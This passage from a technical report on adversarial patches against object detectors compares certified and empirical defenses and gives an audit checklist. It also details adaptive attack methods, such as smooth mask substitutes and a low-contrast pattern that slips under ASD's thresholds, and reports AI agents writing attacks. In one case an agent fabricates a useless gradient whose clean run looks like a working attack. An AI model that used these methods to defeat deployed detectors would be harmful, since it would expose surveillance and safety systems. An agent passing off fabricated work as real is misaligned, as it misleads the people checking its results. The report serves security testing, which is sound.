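The effect of patch size also depends on position. Enlarging the patch from 1% to 10% of the image barely changed the rates for far and close patches, but the rate for patches on the object fell steadily. Shape mattered less. The on-object rate on VOC ranged from 16.8% to 21.3% for rectangles covering 1% of the image, from long horizontal strips to tall vertical ones.

A certificate for patches covering 1% of the image only covers small patches when the target is near the camera. If a person 1.75 metres tall appears 300 pixels high in a frame of 416 by 416 pixels, a 40 cm cardboard square, the size of AdvPatch, is about 69 pixels wide and covers 2.7% of the frame, so the certificate doesn't apply. The square shrinks to 1% only when the person is far enough away to appear about 180 pixels high. Certified recall tends to be higher for larger objects, so moving back also makes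 a certificate less likely.

### What the certificates leave out

Both certificates in their standard form cover a single patch. ObjectSeeker can be extended to two patches by combining masks in pairs, but the computation grows quickly because the detector has to run on each combination. Forty masks give up to 820 different pairs and 11,480 triples. Certification also becomes harder, because a 600-by-1,000-pixel image has more than 10¹¹ possible positions for two patches.

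Xiang and colleagues tested two patches of 0.5% each on 200 VOC images and checked only one in 2,500 of the possible position pairs. ObjectSeeker passed these checks for 51.7% of objects with far patches, 24.6% with close ones and 5.1% with patches on the object. These figures are estimates rather than certificates, because an attack might succeed at an unchecked pair of positions. Xiang and Mittal's smaller test of DetectorGuard had the same limitation. Replacing one patch with two that together covered half its area lowered the on-object rate from 8.7% to 5.0%.

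Neither certificate covers appearing attacks. ObjectSeeker might make them easier, since a false box has to appear in only one masked copy to reach the output. Its high confidence threshold for boxes from masked copies (at least 0.7 to 0.9, depending on the set-up) should reduce this risk, but the proof sets no limit on false boxes. For DetectorGuard, Xiang and Mittal suggest using a second classifier to recheck every box, and they describe this as an empirical defense.

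Both certificates also exclude adversarial clothing and vehicle paint, which cover the whole object. The proofs assume that every pixel outside the patch stays the same. A mirror that reflects glare into the lens would violate this assumption, as would a person who changes posture to hold up a cardboard square.

The two defenses need very different amounts of computation. DetectorGuard took 54.2 milliseconds per VOC image on two GPUs, compared with 54.0 for YOLOv4 alone. On one GPU, it took about twice as long. ObjectSeeker runs the detector 121 times per image in its standard form. Xiang and colleagues reduced its time to 40 milliseconds per image, or 25 frames per second, by using 10 lines in each direction, smaller images and eight GPUs, but a drone is unlikely to carry that many.

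### Newer certificates

ObjectSeeker's guarantee still appears to be the strongest for object detectors facing a worst-case patch. Work since 2024 has mostly improved certificates for image classifiers or given detectors a different kind of guarantee.

Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, verify an unmodified YOLO detector, including the step that removes duplicate boxes, which earlier verification methods for detectors had ignored. Their method runs the detector on copies of an image with small random changes to estimate the range of its outputs. It then checks whether a box with the right class and enough IoU survives duplicate removal for every output in that range. If the check fails for some output, the method tests whether the detector could really produce it, and narrows the range if not.

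The guarantee is probabilistic. With confidence 1 − β, the detector finds the object under at least a fraction 1 − α of the possible changes. With α and β both at 1%, the first step needs about 2,000 random samples. Such a guarantee suits sensor noise better than attacks, because an attacker searches for the rare change that works. The method also covers only small changes to the image, not patches.

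Progress on certified classifiers could help detectors indirectly, since DetectorGuard builds on one. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin et al., 2026) raised certified accuracy by up to 13.4% over PatchCleanser, an earlier certified defense, by choosing masks that cover every possible patch position several times. It requires a known patch size and leaves unknown sizes and video to future work. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, 2025) extends certificates to classifiers that list every class present in an image, which is closer to object detection but does not locate the objects.

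*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends guaranteed warnings to images that the classifier mislabels even without a patch. *MRCert* (2026) aims to certify, after deployment, images that already contain a patch. This would fill a gap for detectors, because ObjectSeeker's certification needs the object's true box and a specified patch, and neither is available for a live camera frame.

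### Certified and empirical defenses compared

In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, certified defenses look weaker than the best empirical ones. The team attacked YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN with patches from T-SEA, an attack designed to transfer between detectors, and measured AP50 for people.

| Defense | YOLOv3, one patch | YOLOv3, two patches | Faster R-CNN, one patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.20 | 29.83 | 43.67 |
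| DetectorGuard | 68.50 | 68.32 | 70.63 |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.16 | 68.91 | 71.45 |
| NutNet | 87.42 | 84.04 | 86.12 |

These scores show how each defense performed under one attack that was not optimized against it. NutNet is an empirical defense, so such scores are the only evidence that it works. No proof limits how far a patch optimized with NutNet switched on could lower its score of 87.42. ObjectSeeker's score could fall too, but ObjectSeeker would still detect the certified objects under every patch within the limits. The table doesn't show how many objects are certified.

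Certified recall is a lower bound on a defense's recall under the worst allowed patch, while recall under any particular attack is an upper bound. The benchmark compares two upper bounds. On VOC, with a 1% patch on the object, ObjectSeeker's lower bound is 18.0%, and NutNet has none above zero. NutNet would be better for a buyer who expects only old patches, but the comparison doesn't settle which defense is better against a capable attacker, because 18.0% is low and NutNet might perform well even without a proof.

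AP50 also undervalues the certified defenses' guarantees. In the truck example, the box around the right half of the truck has an IoU of 12/28, or 0.43, so it would be a miss under AP50 although it counts as a detection under the certificate. AP50 gives no credit for an alert either, although an alert counts as a success under DetectorGuard.

### Checking a certificate

An auditor who receives a certificate with a defended detector can work through these checks:

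1. Find the proof. The abstract of *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) reports "robust provable accuracy" for a YOLO detector trained to recognize patches, but it names no proof. Training on patches does not produce a certificate, however well the detector scores.
2. Write down the allowed patches: how many, how large, which shapes, and whether they may lie on the object. Convert the size from a share of the image into centimetres at the shortest range in the specification. If the vendor certified too small a patch for ObjectSeeker, they can repeat the certification for a larger one without changing the detector.
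3. Establish what counts as success. A certificate that accepts any overlap, any class or an alert may be enough to wake a guard but not to aim a camera or a weapon. If alerts count, find out who responds to them and how many are false.
4. Check that the vendor tested every allowed patch position, or had a proof that covered the gaps. If they sampled positions, treat the result as an estimate.
5. Ask for certified recall on labelled footage from the site, separately for each class and range. An average over large, nearby objects can hide a rate near zero for distant people.
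6. Make sure that certified recall, clean recall and false alarms all come from the same confidence thresholds. Lower thresholds raise certified recall but produce more false boxes, so a vendor could otherwise report each figure at its most flattering setting.
7. Compare the certified system with the delivered one. A new detector, a different image size or a filter that drops briefly seen objects can invalidate the certificate. ObjectSeeker's developers suggest processing only some video frames to save time, and the skipped frames would have no protection.
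8. Attack the certified objects anyway, with patches inside the limits pasted digitally into the certified images. If one of these objects disappears, either the proof or the software has an error, and the auditor should reject the certificate until the vendor finds it.

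## Building an attack against the defended detector

The evidence for a defense without a certificate is only as good as the attacks the defense has survived. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined 13 defenses, mostly for image classifiers. The developers had already tested nearly all of them with adaptive attacks. The new attacks used only well-known techniques but weakened all 13, most of them to the level of an undefended classifier. Many of the developers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without working out how to change it for their own.

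The procedure below is for a tester who has the weights, the code and a full description of the defense.

### The whole system in the loop

The tester starts from the ordinary patch-making procedure and replaces the bare detector with the complete defended system, including the mask, the fill and any step that merges boxes. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, set out a sensible order of work for attacks on image classifiers, which carries over to detectors:

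1. Write one function that takes an image and returns the defended system's scores. On clean images, its output should match that of the delivered software.
2. Make the function differentiable, so that backpropagation can get from the scores back to the patch's pixels.
3. Take a single step in the direction of the gradient and check that the score falls.
4. Repeat the step over many images and transformations until the score stops falling.

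Step 3 takes little time and can expose mistakes in the attack that would otherwise make the defense look robust. In one of the evaluations that Tramèr and colleagues rechecked, two standard attack objectives that normally perform within a few points of each other succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time. The gap arose because the testers' attack code left out an operation that gives every pixel a step of the same size.

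The attack's objective also has to measure what the attacker wants. Suppose ten boxes cover a person and the tester minimizes their average score. A patch that lowers nine of them to 0.1 and leaves the tenth at 0.9 reaches an average of 0.18, but the detector still finds the person. Minimizing the highest score avoids this. A similar mistake made another of the 13 defenses look better than it was. The original attack raised the scores of a set of checking networks when it needed to fool only one, and a corrected objective lowered accuracy from 30% to 11%.

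Averaging over a defense's random choices can make an attack much stronger. ME-Net, which drops random pixels and then reconstructs the image, had 35% accuracy against an attack that used one random draw per step, and 15% when the attack averaged over 40 draws per step.

### Steps without a gradient

Binary masks, rounding and image compression give the attacker no useful gradient, so the patch stops improving even though better patches exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that seven of the nine defenses it studied from one conference relied on gradient masking. Its attacks defeated six of them completely and the seventh partly.

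The simplest remedy is straight-through estimation. Suppose a defense g cleans up the image a little before passing it to the detector f, so that g(x) is close to x. The tester runs g as usual, but on the way back pretends that it changed nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is the general version. The tester picks a smooth function that behaves roughly like g and substitutes it for g on the backward pass only. Using the substitute on both passes made the attack far weaker or useless in the cases Athalye and colleagues tried. Because each gradient is slightly wrong, BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

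Thermometer encoding converts each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros. An adversarially trained classifier with this encoding kept 80% accuracy under its developers' own attack. Another attack used a smooth ramp in place of the jumps between zero and one and lowered accuracy to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

Straight-through estimation is often a poor choice against patch removal. A mask that blackens the patch changes exactly the pixels the attacker controls, so g(x) is nothing like x there. The gradient is computed for improving a black square and contains no information about how to avoid the mask, which erases each improvement. Tramèr and colleagues warn that BPDA works only for steps that are already almost differentiable, but Zhang and colleagues used straight-through estimation against Jedi and SAC, so their scores for these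 two defenses may be too high.

A smooth version of the mask should work better. If the defense marks a pixel when some measure F exceeds a threshold θ, the tester keeps the real threshold on the forward pass and uses this on the backward pass:

$$M\approx\frac{1}{1+e^{-(F-\theta)/T}}$$

The value rises from 0 to 1 around the threshold θ, and T controls how gradually it rises. The attacker can now use backpropagation to find which pixels to change to bring F below θ.

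### Penalties and restrictions

The tester can also penalize patterns that the defense would mark. If N measures how conspicuous the patch is to the defense, the objective becomes

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\,s\big(D(A(x,\delta,t))\big)+\mu\,N\big(A(x,\delta,t)\big)\big]$$

For a defense with its own patch-finding network, N can be that network's confidence that a patch is present. Both Zhang and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues attacked NAPGuard this way. Zheng and colleagues penalized roughness when attacking LGS, which looks for sharp edges.

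If the weight μ is too small, the defense finds the patch, and if it is too large, the optimizer produces a plain square that evades the defense but doesn't hide anyone from the detector. The tester should therefore try several values. The tester should also penalize only the amount by which a pattern exceeds the defense's threshold, since the attacker gains nothing by going further below it.

The alternative is to allow only patterns that the defense cannot mark, such as soft colour transitions against LGS or a few flat colours against Jedi. This method doesn't need the defense's gradient, so it can succeed where gradient masking defeats the others. However, a restricted pattern may be too weak to fool even an undefended detector. The tester should check this and, if the pattern has little effect there, loosen the restriction before attributing the attack's failure to the defense.

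### How ASD finds a patch

Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD) is the masking step that Zhang and colleagues put in front of adversarially trained detectors. It is a good worked example because a tester can calculate by hand what it will mark.

ASD looks for strong contrast at several scales. It converts the image to greyscale, with black as 0 and white as 1, and divides it into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. In a block with a and b in the top row and c and d below them, it computes

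$$h=\tfrac{1}{2}(b+d-a-c),\quad v=\tfrac{1}{2}(c+d-a-b),\quad q=\tfrac{1}{2}(a+d-b-c)$$

$$F=\sqrt{h^2+v^2+q^2}$$

These are the contrasts between left and right, top and bottom, and the two diagonals. Together they form one level of a discrete wavelet transform, which separates an image's details by size and records where each one lies. ASD averages F over 3 by 3 neighbouring blocks and marks a block if the average exceeds 0.17. In a striped area where the left pixels of each block are 0.4 and the right ones 0.6, F is 0.2, so ASD marks the area. If the stripes are 0.42 and 0.58 instead, F is 0.16 and ASD does not mark it.

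ASD then replaces each block with half the sum of its pixels and repeats the calculation on this coarser image. Halving the sum of four pixels doubles the brightness scale, so the threshold also doubles, to 0.34 at the second level and 0.68 at the third, where each block covers 8 by 8 original pixels. ASD blurs every area it marked at any level. It runs the detector on four versions of the image, one untouched and the others masked using one, two and three levels, and merges the resulting boxes.

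### Three attacks on ASD

Zhang and colleagues designed three adaptive attacks and ran them with AdvPatch against Faster R-CNN:

- The direct attack backpropagates through the detector and the blur.
- The penalty attack adds the squares of h, v and q at all levels to the objective.
- The limited-range attack allows only pixel values from 0.415 to 0.585, which is 0.5 plus or minus half the threshold.

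The limits in the last attack follow from how the mask is calculated. If every pixel in a pattern is within ε of mid-grey, F can't exceed 2ε at the first level, 4ε at the second and 8ε at the third. When ε is 0.085, these maximums are 0.17, 0.34 and 0.68, which equal the three thresholds. ASD marks only what exceeds a threshold, so it can't mark the inside of such a patch, although it may mark the edge where the patch meets the clothing.

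The table gives AP50 in percent. The last column is for patches optimized against the undefended detector.

| System | Direct | Penalty | Limited range | Non-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASD with an ordinary detector | 71.68 | 71.85 | 58.78 | 83.75 |
| ASD with an adversarially trained detector | 90.04 | 88.00 | 92.71 | 93.21 |

With the ordinary detector, the limited-range attack was the strongest by about 13 points. The other two attacks could have used any pattern, including the low-contrast one that brought AP50 down to 58.78%, but they failed to find it. A likely reason is that the mask uses a hard threshold to decide where to blur. Zhang and colleagues point out that the gradient passes through the blur, but they don't mention a smooth substitute for the threshold. The direct attack could therefore learn to make a patch that works better when blurred, but not one that avoids the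 blur.

Against the adversarially trained detector, the penalty attack became the strongest. The limited-range attack did hardly better than an old patch, presumably because such a detector handles faint patterns well. A tester who had picked the limited-range attack on the first system and run only that attack on the second would have reported 92.71% instead of 88.00%. Any change to the detector, the defense or a threshold is therefore a reason to run all the attacks again.

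### An attack that ASD still has to face

Zhang and colleagues prove that a small change to the pixels produces little wavelet detail, but not that a pattern with little wavelet detail is a small change. They need the second claim to argue that each part of their system protects against the attacks the other misses. In their view, a pattern that escapes the mask must be a small change to the image, and adversarial training protects against small changes.

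A smooth ramp is a counterexample. If brightness rises by r per pixel, F is r at the first level, 4r at the second and 16r at the third. ASD does not mask the ramp as long as 16r stays below 0.68, so r can be as large as 0.042. At that rate, a pattern can go from black to white in 24 pixels. Three or four such ramps fit across a patch 95 pixels wide, and their contrast is far greater than that of the changes used in the detector's training, which were at most 8/255 of the brightness range.

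Soft, high-contrast blotches might not defeat ASD, because they would still have to fool the detector. The penalty attack could have produced them, yet it left AP50 at 88.00%. However, it penalized all wavelet detail, including detail too weak for ASD to mark, and Zhang and colleagues report only one setting of the penalty's weight. Tests of ASD should include an attack that penalizes only the excess over each threshold, with some runs starting from blurred patterns.

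### Keeping the worst result

After running several attacks, the tester reports the result of the most damaging one, not the average. Athalye and colleagues go further and recommend counting the best attack for each image. Suppose patch A hides people in 40 of 100 images, patch B hides them in 35, and at least one of the two works in 60. The success rate is 40% for the best single patch and 60% when the best patch is chosen for each image.

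For a printed patch, 40% is the fairer figure, because an attacker wearing one can't swap it for another between video frames. If the attacker can choose a patch to suit the place and time of day, the 60% becomes relevant, and the tester should group the images by site and lighting and take the best patch for each group.

The tester should use different kinds of attack, because ten runs of the direct attack with different starting patterns would probably not have uncovered the 58.78% result for ASD. A reasonable minimum is a direct attack with smooth substitutes, a penalty attack at several weights, a restricted pattern, patches transferred from other detectors, and a query attack that uses only the system's scores. It also helps to keep each attack simple, so that the tester has fewer possible causes to check when one fails. Tramèr and colleagues found that their successful attacks were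 consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers, and they added complications only when plain gradient descent failed.

### Signs that the attack failed

Several symptoms suggest that a high score is due to a poor attack rather than a good defense. The table takes the symptoms described by Athalye and colleagues and by Tramèr and colleagues and adapts them to patches. A white-box attack uses the system's weights and gradients.

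| Symptom | Why it is suspicious | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step does more damage than many | The longer attack should do at least as well | Smaller steps, or a smoother substitute on the backward pass |
| A transferred or query-only patch beats the white-box attack | An attacker with the weights could have made the same patch | Start the white-box attack from the better patch |
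| A larger patch does no more damage | The larger area has room for the smaller patch | Start from the smaller patch and let the optimizer fill in the rest |
| Random patterns succeed where optimized ones fail | The gradient is pointing the wrong way | Check the code and the objective |
| Results depend heavily on the random seed | The optimizer gets stuck in different places | More starting patterns, and more draws per step if the defense is random |

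Thermometer encoding showed the second symptom, in which an attack that uses less information about the defense does better than one that uses more, before anyone broke it. Its developers' white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, while adversarial images made on a different classifier had already lowered it to 67%. Similarly, the adaptive attack on AdROD that used ten generated detectors did worse than a non-adaptive patch.

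According to Tramèr and colleagues, repeating an attack from new random starting points can often lower accuracy by 10% or more, so a single run is weak evidence that a defense works, even if it used many steps.

If extra steps make no difference, the attack may have converged or may be stuck. Checking how the objective changes during the run can help tell which. In an attack on a defense called k-Winners-Take-All, the objective fluctuated without steadily improving, even over 400 steps. The defense keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network, so tiny changes to the image cause abrupt changes in the output. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 slightly altered copies of each image, and accuracy fell to 0%. For an adversarially trained version with a claimed accuracy of 50.0%, it fell to 0.16%.

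If the attack's score levels off smoothly at about the same value from many starting patterns, that suggests the attack has converged. For one of the 13 defenses Tramèr and colleagues studied, doubling the number of steps and using ten starting points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. They stopped there because of this result and because both the defense and the attack were simple.

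Testers can check the test itself by making the patch as large as the object. The original version of this check was for classifiers, which should fail completely when the attacker can change the whole image without limit. Similarly, an opaque patch over a whole person should bring detection close to zero, whatever its pattern. If the detector still reports people, it may be relying on their surroundings, or the code may be pasting the patch in the wrong place.

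The absence of these symptoms doesn't prove that a defense works. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that a list of five such signs is not a sufficient test, because it misses some cases of gradient masking. They focus on defenses that inject random noise into the network. Transferred patches have limits too. Even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so their failure is weak evidence for a defense that claims to stop only half of all attacks.

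### Are PAD and DIFFender robust?

Zheng and colleagues conclude from their adaptive attacks that most patch finders are easy to bypass but that PAD and DIFFender are "relatively robust". They attribute PAD's result to its use of the complex Segment Anything Model and of differences in meaning between the patch and its surroundings, which make it hard to optimize a patch with gradients. They attribute DIFFender's result to the randomness of its diffusion model. Both explanations address why a successful patch is hard to find, but neither gives a reason to think that none exists. Gradient masking would produce the same results.

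Zheng and colleagues have a better argument for Z-Mask and Jedi. They argue that suppressing the signal each defense looks for also weakens the patch. That signal is strong activity inside the detector for Z-Mask and varied pixels for Jedi. If the trade-off is real, better optimization can't remove it. A tester can measure it by increasing the penalty on the signal in steps and recording how much each patch still lowers AP50 on the undefended detector.

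The attack on PAD did not use PAD's gradients. Zheng and colleagues describe them as "non-traceable" and instead required the patch to match its surroundings in content and appearance. This restriction is legitimate, but it is only one approach, and it may have produced patches too weak to fool any detector. The Segment Anything Model is a neural network, so at least part of PAD's calculation has usable gradients. The difficulty more likely lies in the steps that turn the model's output into separate outlines and choose among them, and BPDA was invented for steps of this kind.

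Two experiments would help settle whether PAD's apparent robustness comes from gradient masking. In the first, the tester replaces PAD's selection steps with smooth versions on the backward pass and optimizes the patch through the whole system. In the second, the tester starts from the best patch so far and improves it using only the scores from the real system. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, so the 1,079 queries that PatchBandit typically needed against YOLOv5 would take nine hours for a single image, and a patch that works on many images would need far more queries. Running many machines at once would make this attack possible, though expensive, so PAD's slowness should not count as robustness. If either attack does much better than Zheng and colleagues' attack, PAD's apparent robustness was at least partly gradient masking.

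PixelDefend, an earlier defense, is a discouraging precedent for DIFFender. Like DIFFender, it used a generative model to clean images before classifying them, and its developers claimed 46% accuracy under attack. They dismissed an attack through the whole system as too difficult and computationally demanding, but Athalye and colleagues got around the difficult gradients with BPDA and lowered the accuracy to 9%. The comparison isn't exact. PixelDefend removes faint changes, while DIFFender repaints a whole patch, so the tester would also need a smooth version of DIFFender's mask.

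The most informative experiment on DIFFender would vary its randomness. The tester first fixes the random numbers and attacks that version, then lets them vary and averages the gradient over 1, 10 and 40 draws per step in separate runs. The final test should use new draws for all patches from the varying version. If AP50 keeps falling as the number of draws increases, the randomness was only making the gradient noisy. If the fixed version also withstands every attack, randomness can't explain the robustness, and the defense may rely on a property that an attacker can't easily keep out of a patch. Query attacks are less useful here because they do poorly against randomized defenses unless the attacker averages the scores over repeated queries.

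"Relatively robust" can also be misleading when a defense performs poorly to begin with. In the main benchmark, which used non-adaptive patches, DIFFender had the lowest average AP50 of the nine empirical defenses, at 56.23%, compared with 76.12% for PAD. It therefore had less accuracy to lose under an adaptive attack. The version that Zheng and colleagues attacked was also partly their own reconstruction.

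If an attack fails in these experiments, the tester should run the same code, as a positive control, against a defense with a known weakness, such as SAC, which Zheng and colleagues bypassed easily. If the code can't beat SAC either, its failure against PAD isn't evidence that PAD is robust. Until someone runs such experiments, a buyer should treat PAD and DIFFender as defenses that nobody has yet attacked properly.

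### Attacks written by AI agents

Writing a separate attack for each defense takes expert time, which is one reason so many evaluations stop early. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that no automated tool could do this work comprehensively. They were thinking of fixed programs such as AutoAttack, which they compared with their own attacks on four defenses. On two of the four, AutoAttack succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defenses that detect and reject adversarial images.

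Another kind of tool is an AI agent that reads a defense's code and writes a new attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues gave agents 51 working implementations of published defenses for image classifiers, along with 24 simplified versions used as exercises in a self-study course. A defense counted as broken if the attack cut accuracy to less than half its original level. The best agent on the published code, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51. An agent based on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises but only 6 of the 51. In the paper's final version, a combination of agents broke 37% of the published implementations and 87% of the exercises.

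Those agents used models from 2025 or earlier, and models have since become much better at programming, so the figures are best treated as a minimum. Agents can also invent attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help devised algorithms for attacking language models, and these algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

Anyone supervising newer agents can learn from where the 2025 agents got stuck. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent got 31 of the 51 implementations running, made 22 of them differentiable, and found a useful gradient direction for 13. In one case, a step had no gradient, so the agent made one up that just added up the input pixels. The code ran without errors, but the gradient was useless for finding an attack. When a defense masked its gradients in a way that still allowed small steps, the agent never found the right fix. An agent's failure can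 therefore look just like a successful defense, so the tester should check its work for the same symptoms as any other attack.

Model fees ranged from $0.51 to $3.74 per defense. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the cheapest, and given its success rate on published code, it cost about $4 for each defense it broke. Those defenses protected classifiers against faint changes to the whole image. A patch attack on a detector needs more computing time because one pattern has to work across many images and transformations, and a slow defense such as PAD multiplies that time. The work of testing therefore shifts from writing attacks to running them and checking the results.

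A tester can now have several AI agents attack the same defense independently, each with a different approach, and keep the defense's worst result. An attacker who has obtained the detector's weights and code can now do the same without being an expert in adversarial attacks, so a vendor can't rely on a shortage of skilled attackers.

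## How published defenses fared against adaptive attacks

Three studies have each compared many defenses under the same conditions. The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues mostly uses patches made without regard to the defense, but it also includes a smaller set of adaptive tests. Li and colleagues attacked every defense adaptively in their PBCAT paper. Zhang and colleagues did the same in their ASD paper, but they put the older defenses in front of an adversarially trained detector.

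Only four patch finders appear in all three comparisons: LGS, SAC, Jedi and NAPGuard. NutNet and PAD had the two best averages in the benchmark, but neither of the other studies tested them.

### Patches made without the defense in mind

Zheng and colleagues took 1,000 photographs of people from INRIA and COCO, fitted them to 416 by 416 pixels, and attached a patch to every person. They optimized patches against each of 11 undefended detectors, then placed each of nine empirical defenses in front of the detectors. Without a defense, AP50 for people averaged 30.74%.

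| Defense | Mean AP50 | Lowest AP50 for any detector and attack |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| LGS (modified) | 71.58 | 29.55 |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.12 | 26.59 |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 |
| Z-Mask | 56.71 | 6.43 |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 |

The top three averages are within 0.6 points of one another, but NutNet's lowest score is 15 points above PAD's. Eight of the nine lowest scores come from DDETR, a transformer-based detector that averaged 4.56% without a defense. For someone choosing a defense, the results for their own detector are therefore more useful than the overall average.

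The main comparison apparently leaves out two of the attacks, so even the right-hand column does not show the worst case. SAC's lowest score in that comparison is 20.62%, but it scored 4.17% against AdvCloak before retraining. In the same AdvCloak test, Zheng and colleagues measured 64.14% for NutNet, 59.04% for PAD and 30.56% for LGS.

Increasing the number of T-SEA patches from one to three lowered each defense's score by only 1 to 8 points on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. The undefended detectors lost 5 and 7 points, respectively.

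The leading defenses differ more clearly in speed than in accuracy. SAC was the fastest of the nine defenses, and NutNet was among the fastest. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, so it is suitable only for stored photographs.

Zheng and colleagues also tried an appearing attack, pasting a patch that looked like a person to YOLOv2 into photographs without people. They measured how reliably six detectors falsely reported a person. The score was zero on every detector with PAD or NutNet, and close to zero with NAPGuard. Ad-YOLO hardly helped, because it still reported the patch as a person.

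Ad-YOLO was not the only defense that made matters worse, although the paper says it was. In the paper's own results for the SSD detector, the false-person score rose from 2.99% without a defense to 12.58% with DIFFender and 12.01% with Z-Mask.

### Masks with the same accuracy and different effects

NutNet restored more detections than NAPGuard even though its masks were less accurate. This mismatch arises partly because researchers score masks by IoU, which is lowered both by missing part of the patch and by covering too much of the background.

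Suppose a patch has 3,000 pixels. A mask that covers the whole patch plus 6,000 surrounding pixels has an IoU of 3,000/9,000, or one third. A mask that covers 1,000 pixels of the patch and nothing else has the same IoU. The larger mask removes the whole patch but may also hide part of the person, while the smaller one leaves two thirds of the patch visible.

The results against AdvPatch fit this explanation. SAC, NutNet and PAD all drew masks that overlapped the true patch by about 21%, but AP50 was 52.37% with SAC, 72.32% with NutNet and 68.36% with PAD. According to Zheng and colleagues, SAC tends to draw small masks, while PAD also marks a lot of background.

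### Failures on high-resolution images

PAD and NAPGuard can also fail against patches that weren't adapted to them. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained patches against YOLOv2 on INRIA photographs. They padded about half of the training images to 1,920 by 1,920 pixels so that people filled less of the frame. They then tested the patches on larger images from driving datasets, which are about 1,200 to 1,900 pixels wide.

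An attack on an image succeeded if at least one person had no detection box touching them. This is a much stricter rule than requiring an IoU below 0.5.

| Images | NAPGuard's AP50 at finding patches | Attack success without PAD | Attack success with PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 99.46 | 23.25 | 18.02 |
| KITTI | 58.15 | 38.37 | 50.68 |
| BDD100K | 50.91 | 60.04 | 57.32 |
| nuImages | 42.92 | 54.44 | 48.05 |
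| A2D2 | 49.73 | 43.12 | 48.40 |

On two of the four driving datasets, PAD made the attack more successful. It often missed all or most of the patch, and it sometimes mistook buildings behind pedestrians for patches. NAPGuard drew boxes that were too small or missed the patch.

Cao and colleagues say the results on INRIA were better because both defenses were trained on it. That may be true of NAPGuard, but PAD needs no training on patches. PAD's trouble more likely comes from the small size of the people and patches, which Cao and colleagues also mention.

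The success rates overstate the patterns' effect. A frame with ten pedestrians counts as a success if the detector misses one of them, and distant pedestrians are easy to miss. Even patches of random pixels succeeded in 16% to 23% of images, depending on the detector, averaged over eight datasets. The NAPGuard column measures how well NAPGuard finds patches, not how many people the detector finds afterwards. But NAPGuard can't remove a patch it misses, so a fall from 99% to about 50% suggests that it protects the detector less well.

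A buyer whose camera produces large frames with small, distant people can't rely on scores from 416-pixel photographs. The vendor should repeat even the non-adaptive tests at the camera's resolution.

### Adaptive attacks in the benchmark

Zheng and colleagues published their results against adaptive attacks as a chart, without a table of scores. PAD, DIFFender, Z-Mask and Jedi held up comparatively well. SAC was easy to bypass, and Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard, NutNet and LGS were also more vulnerable than those four.

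Of the three defenses that performed best against non-adaptive patches, only PAD remained relatively robust under adaptive attack. The other three relatively robust defenses had the lowest averages against non-adaptive patches.

The attacks probably differed in strength, so this ranking may not be reliable. Zheng and colleagues repeated the adaptive attacks from the original papers for SAC, Z-Mask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, and designed their own attacks for the other defenses. Tramèr and colleagues showed that surviving an attack by a defense's own developers is weak evidence of robustness.

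SAC's results depend heavily on the test set-up. In the paper that introduced SAC, Liu and colleagues put one square patch at a random place in each image and computed a new patch for every image. They measured mean average precision over all classes at an IoU of 0.5.

| Images, with a patch of 100 by 100 pixels | No defense | SAC, non-adaptive attack | SAC, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday photographs) | 14.4 | 45.0 | 44.0 |
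| xView (overhead images) | 5.3 | 23.2 | 22.1 |

Most of SAC's resistance to adaptive attack came from training its segmenter on patches designed to evade it. With neither this training nor shape completion, SAC scored 18.7% on COCO under adaptive attack. The training raised the score to 40.5%, and shape completion added another 3.5 points.

Liu and colleagues argue that their attack, which optimizes a separate patch for each image, is stronger than one that uses the same patch on every image. This is true if the attack finds the best possible patch for each image, but their 200 optimization steps may not have found it.

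The benchmark's patches also differ from those SAC was trained on. Most are smoother, because the attacks penalize total variation. Each is attached to a person, whereas SAC was trained on 100-by-100-pixel patches placed at random. SAC scored only 60.88% in the benchmark before anyone adapted a patch to it, so it probably has trouble recognizing even the unadapted patches.

### Four defenses in three comparisons

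The table gives Faster R-CNN's AP50 for detecting people. The top row is an average over several attacks on INRIA and COCO photographs. In the other rows, the patch attacks use INRIA photographs and the texture attacks use rendered people.

| Test | No patch finder | LGS | SAC | Jedi | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary detector** | | | | | |
| Non-adaptive patches (Zheng and colleagues) | 46.37 | 80.55 | 65.78 | 68.08 | 85.81 |
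| Adaptive AdvPatch (Li and colleagues) | 37.3 | 24.1 | 57.1 | 64.4 | 47.0 |
| Adaptive AdvTexture (Li and colleagues) | 0.2 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Adaptive AdvCaT (Li and colleagues) | 0.3 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
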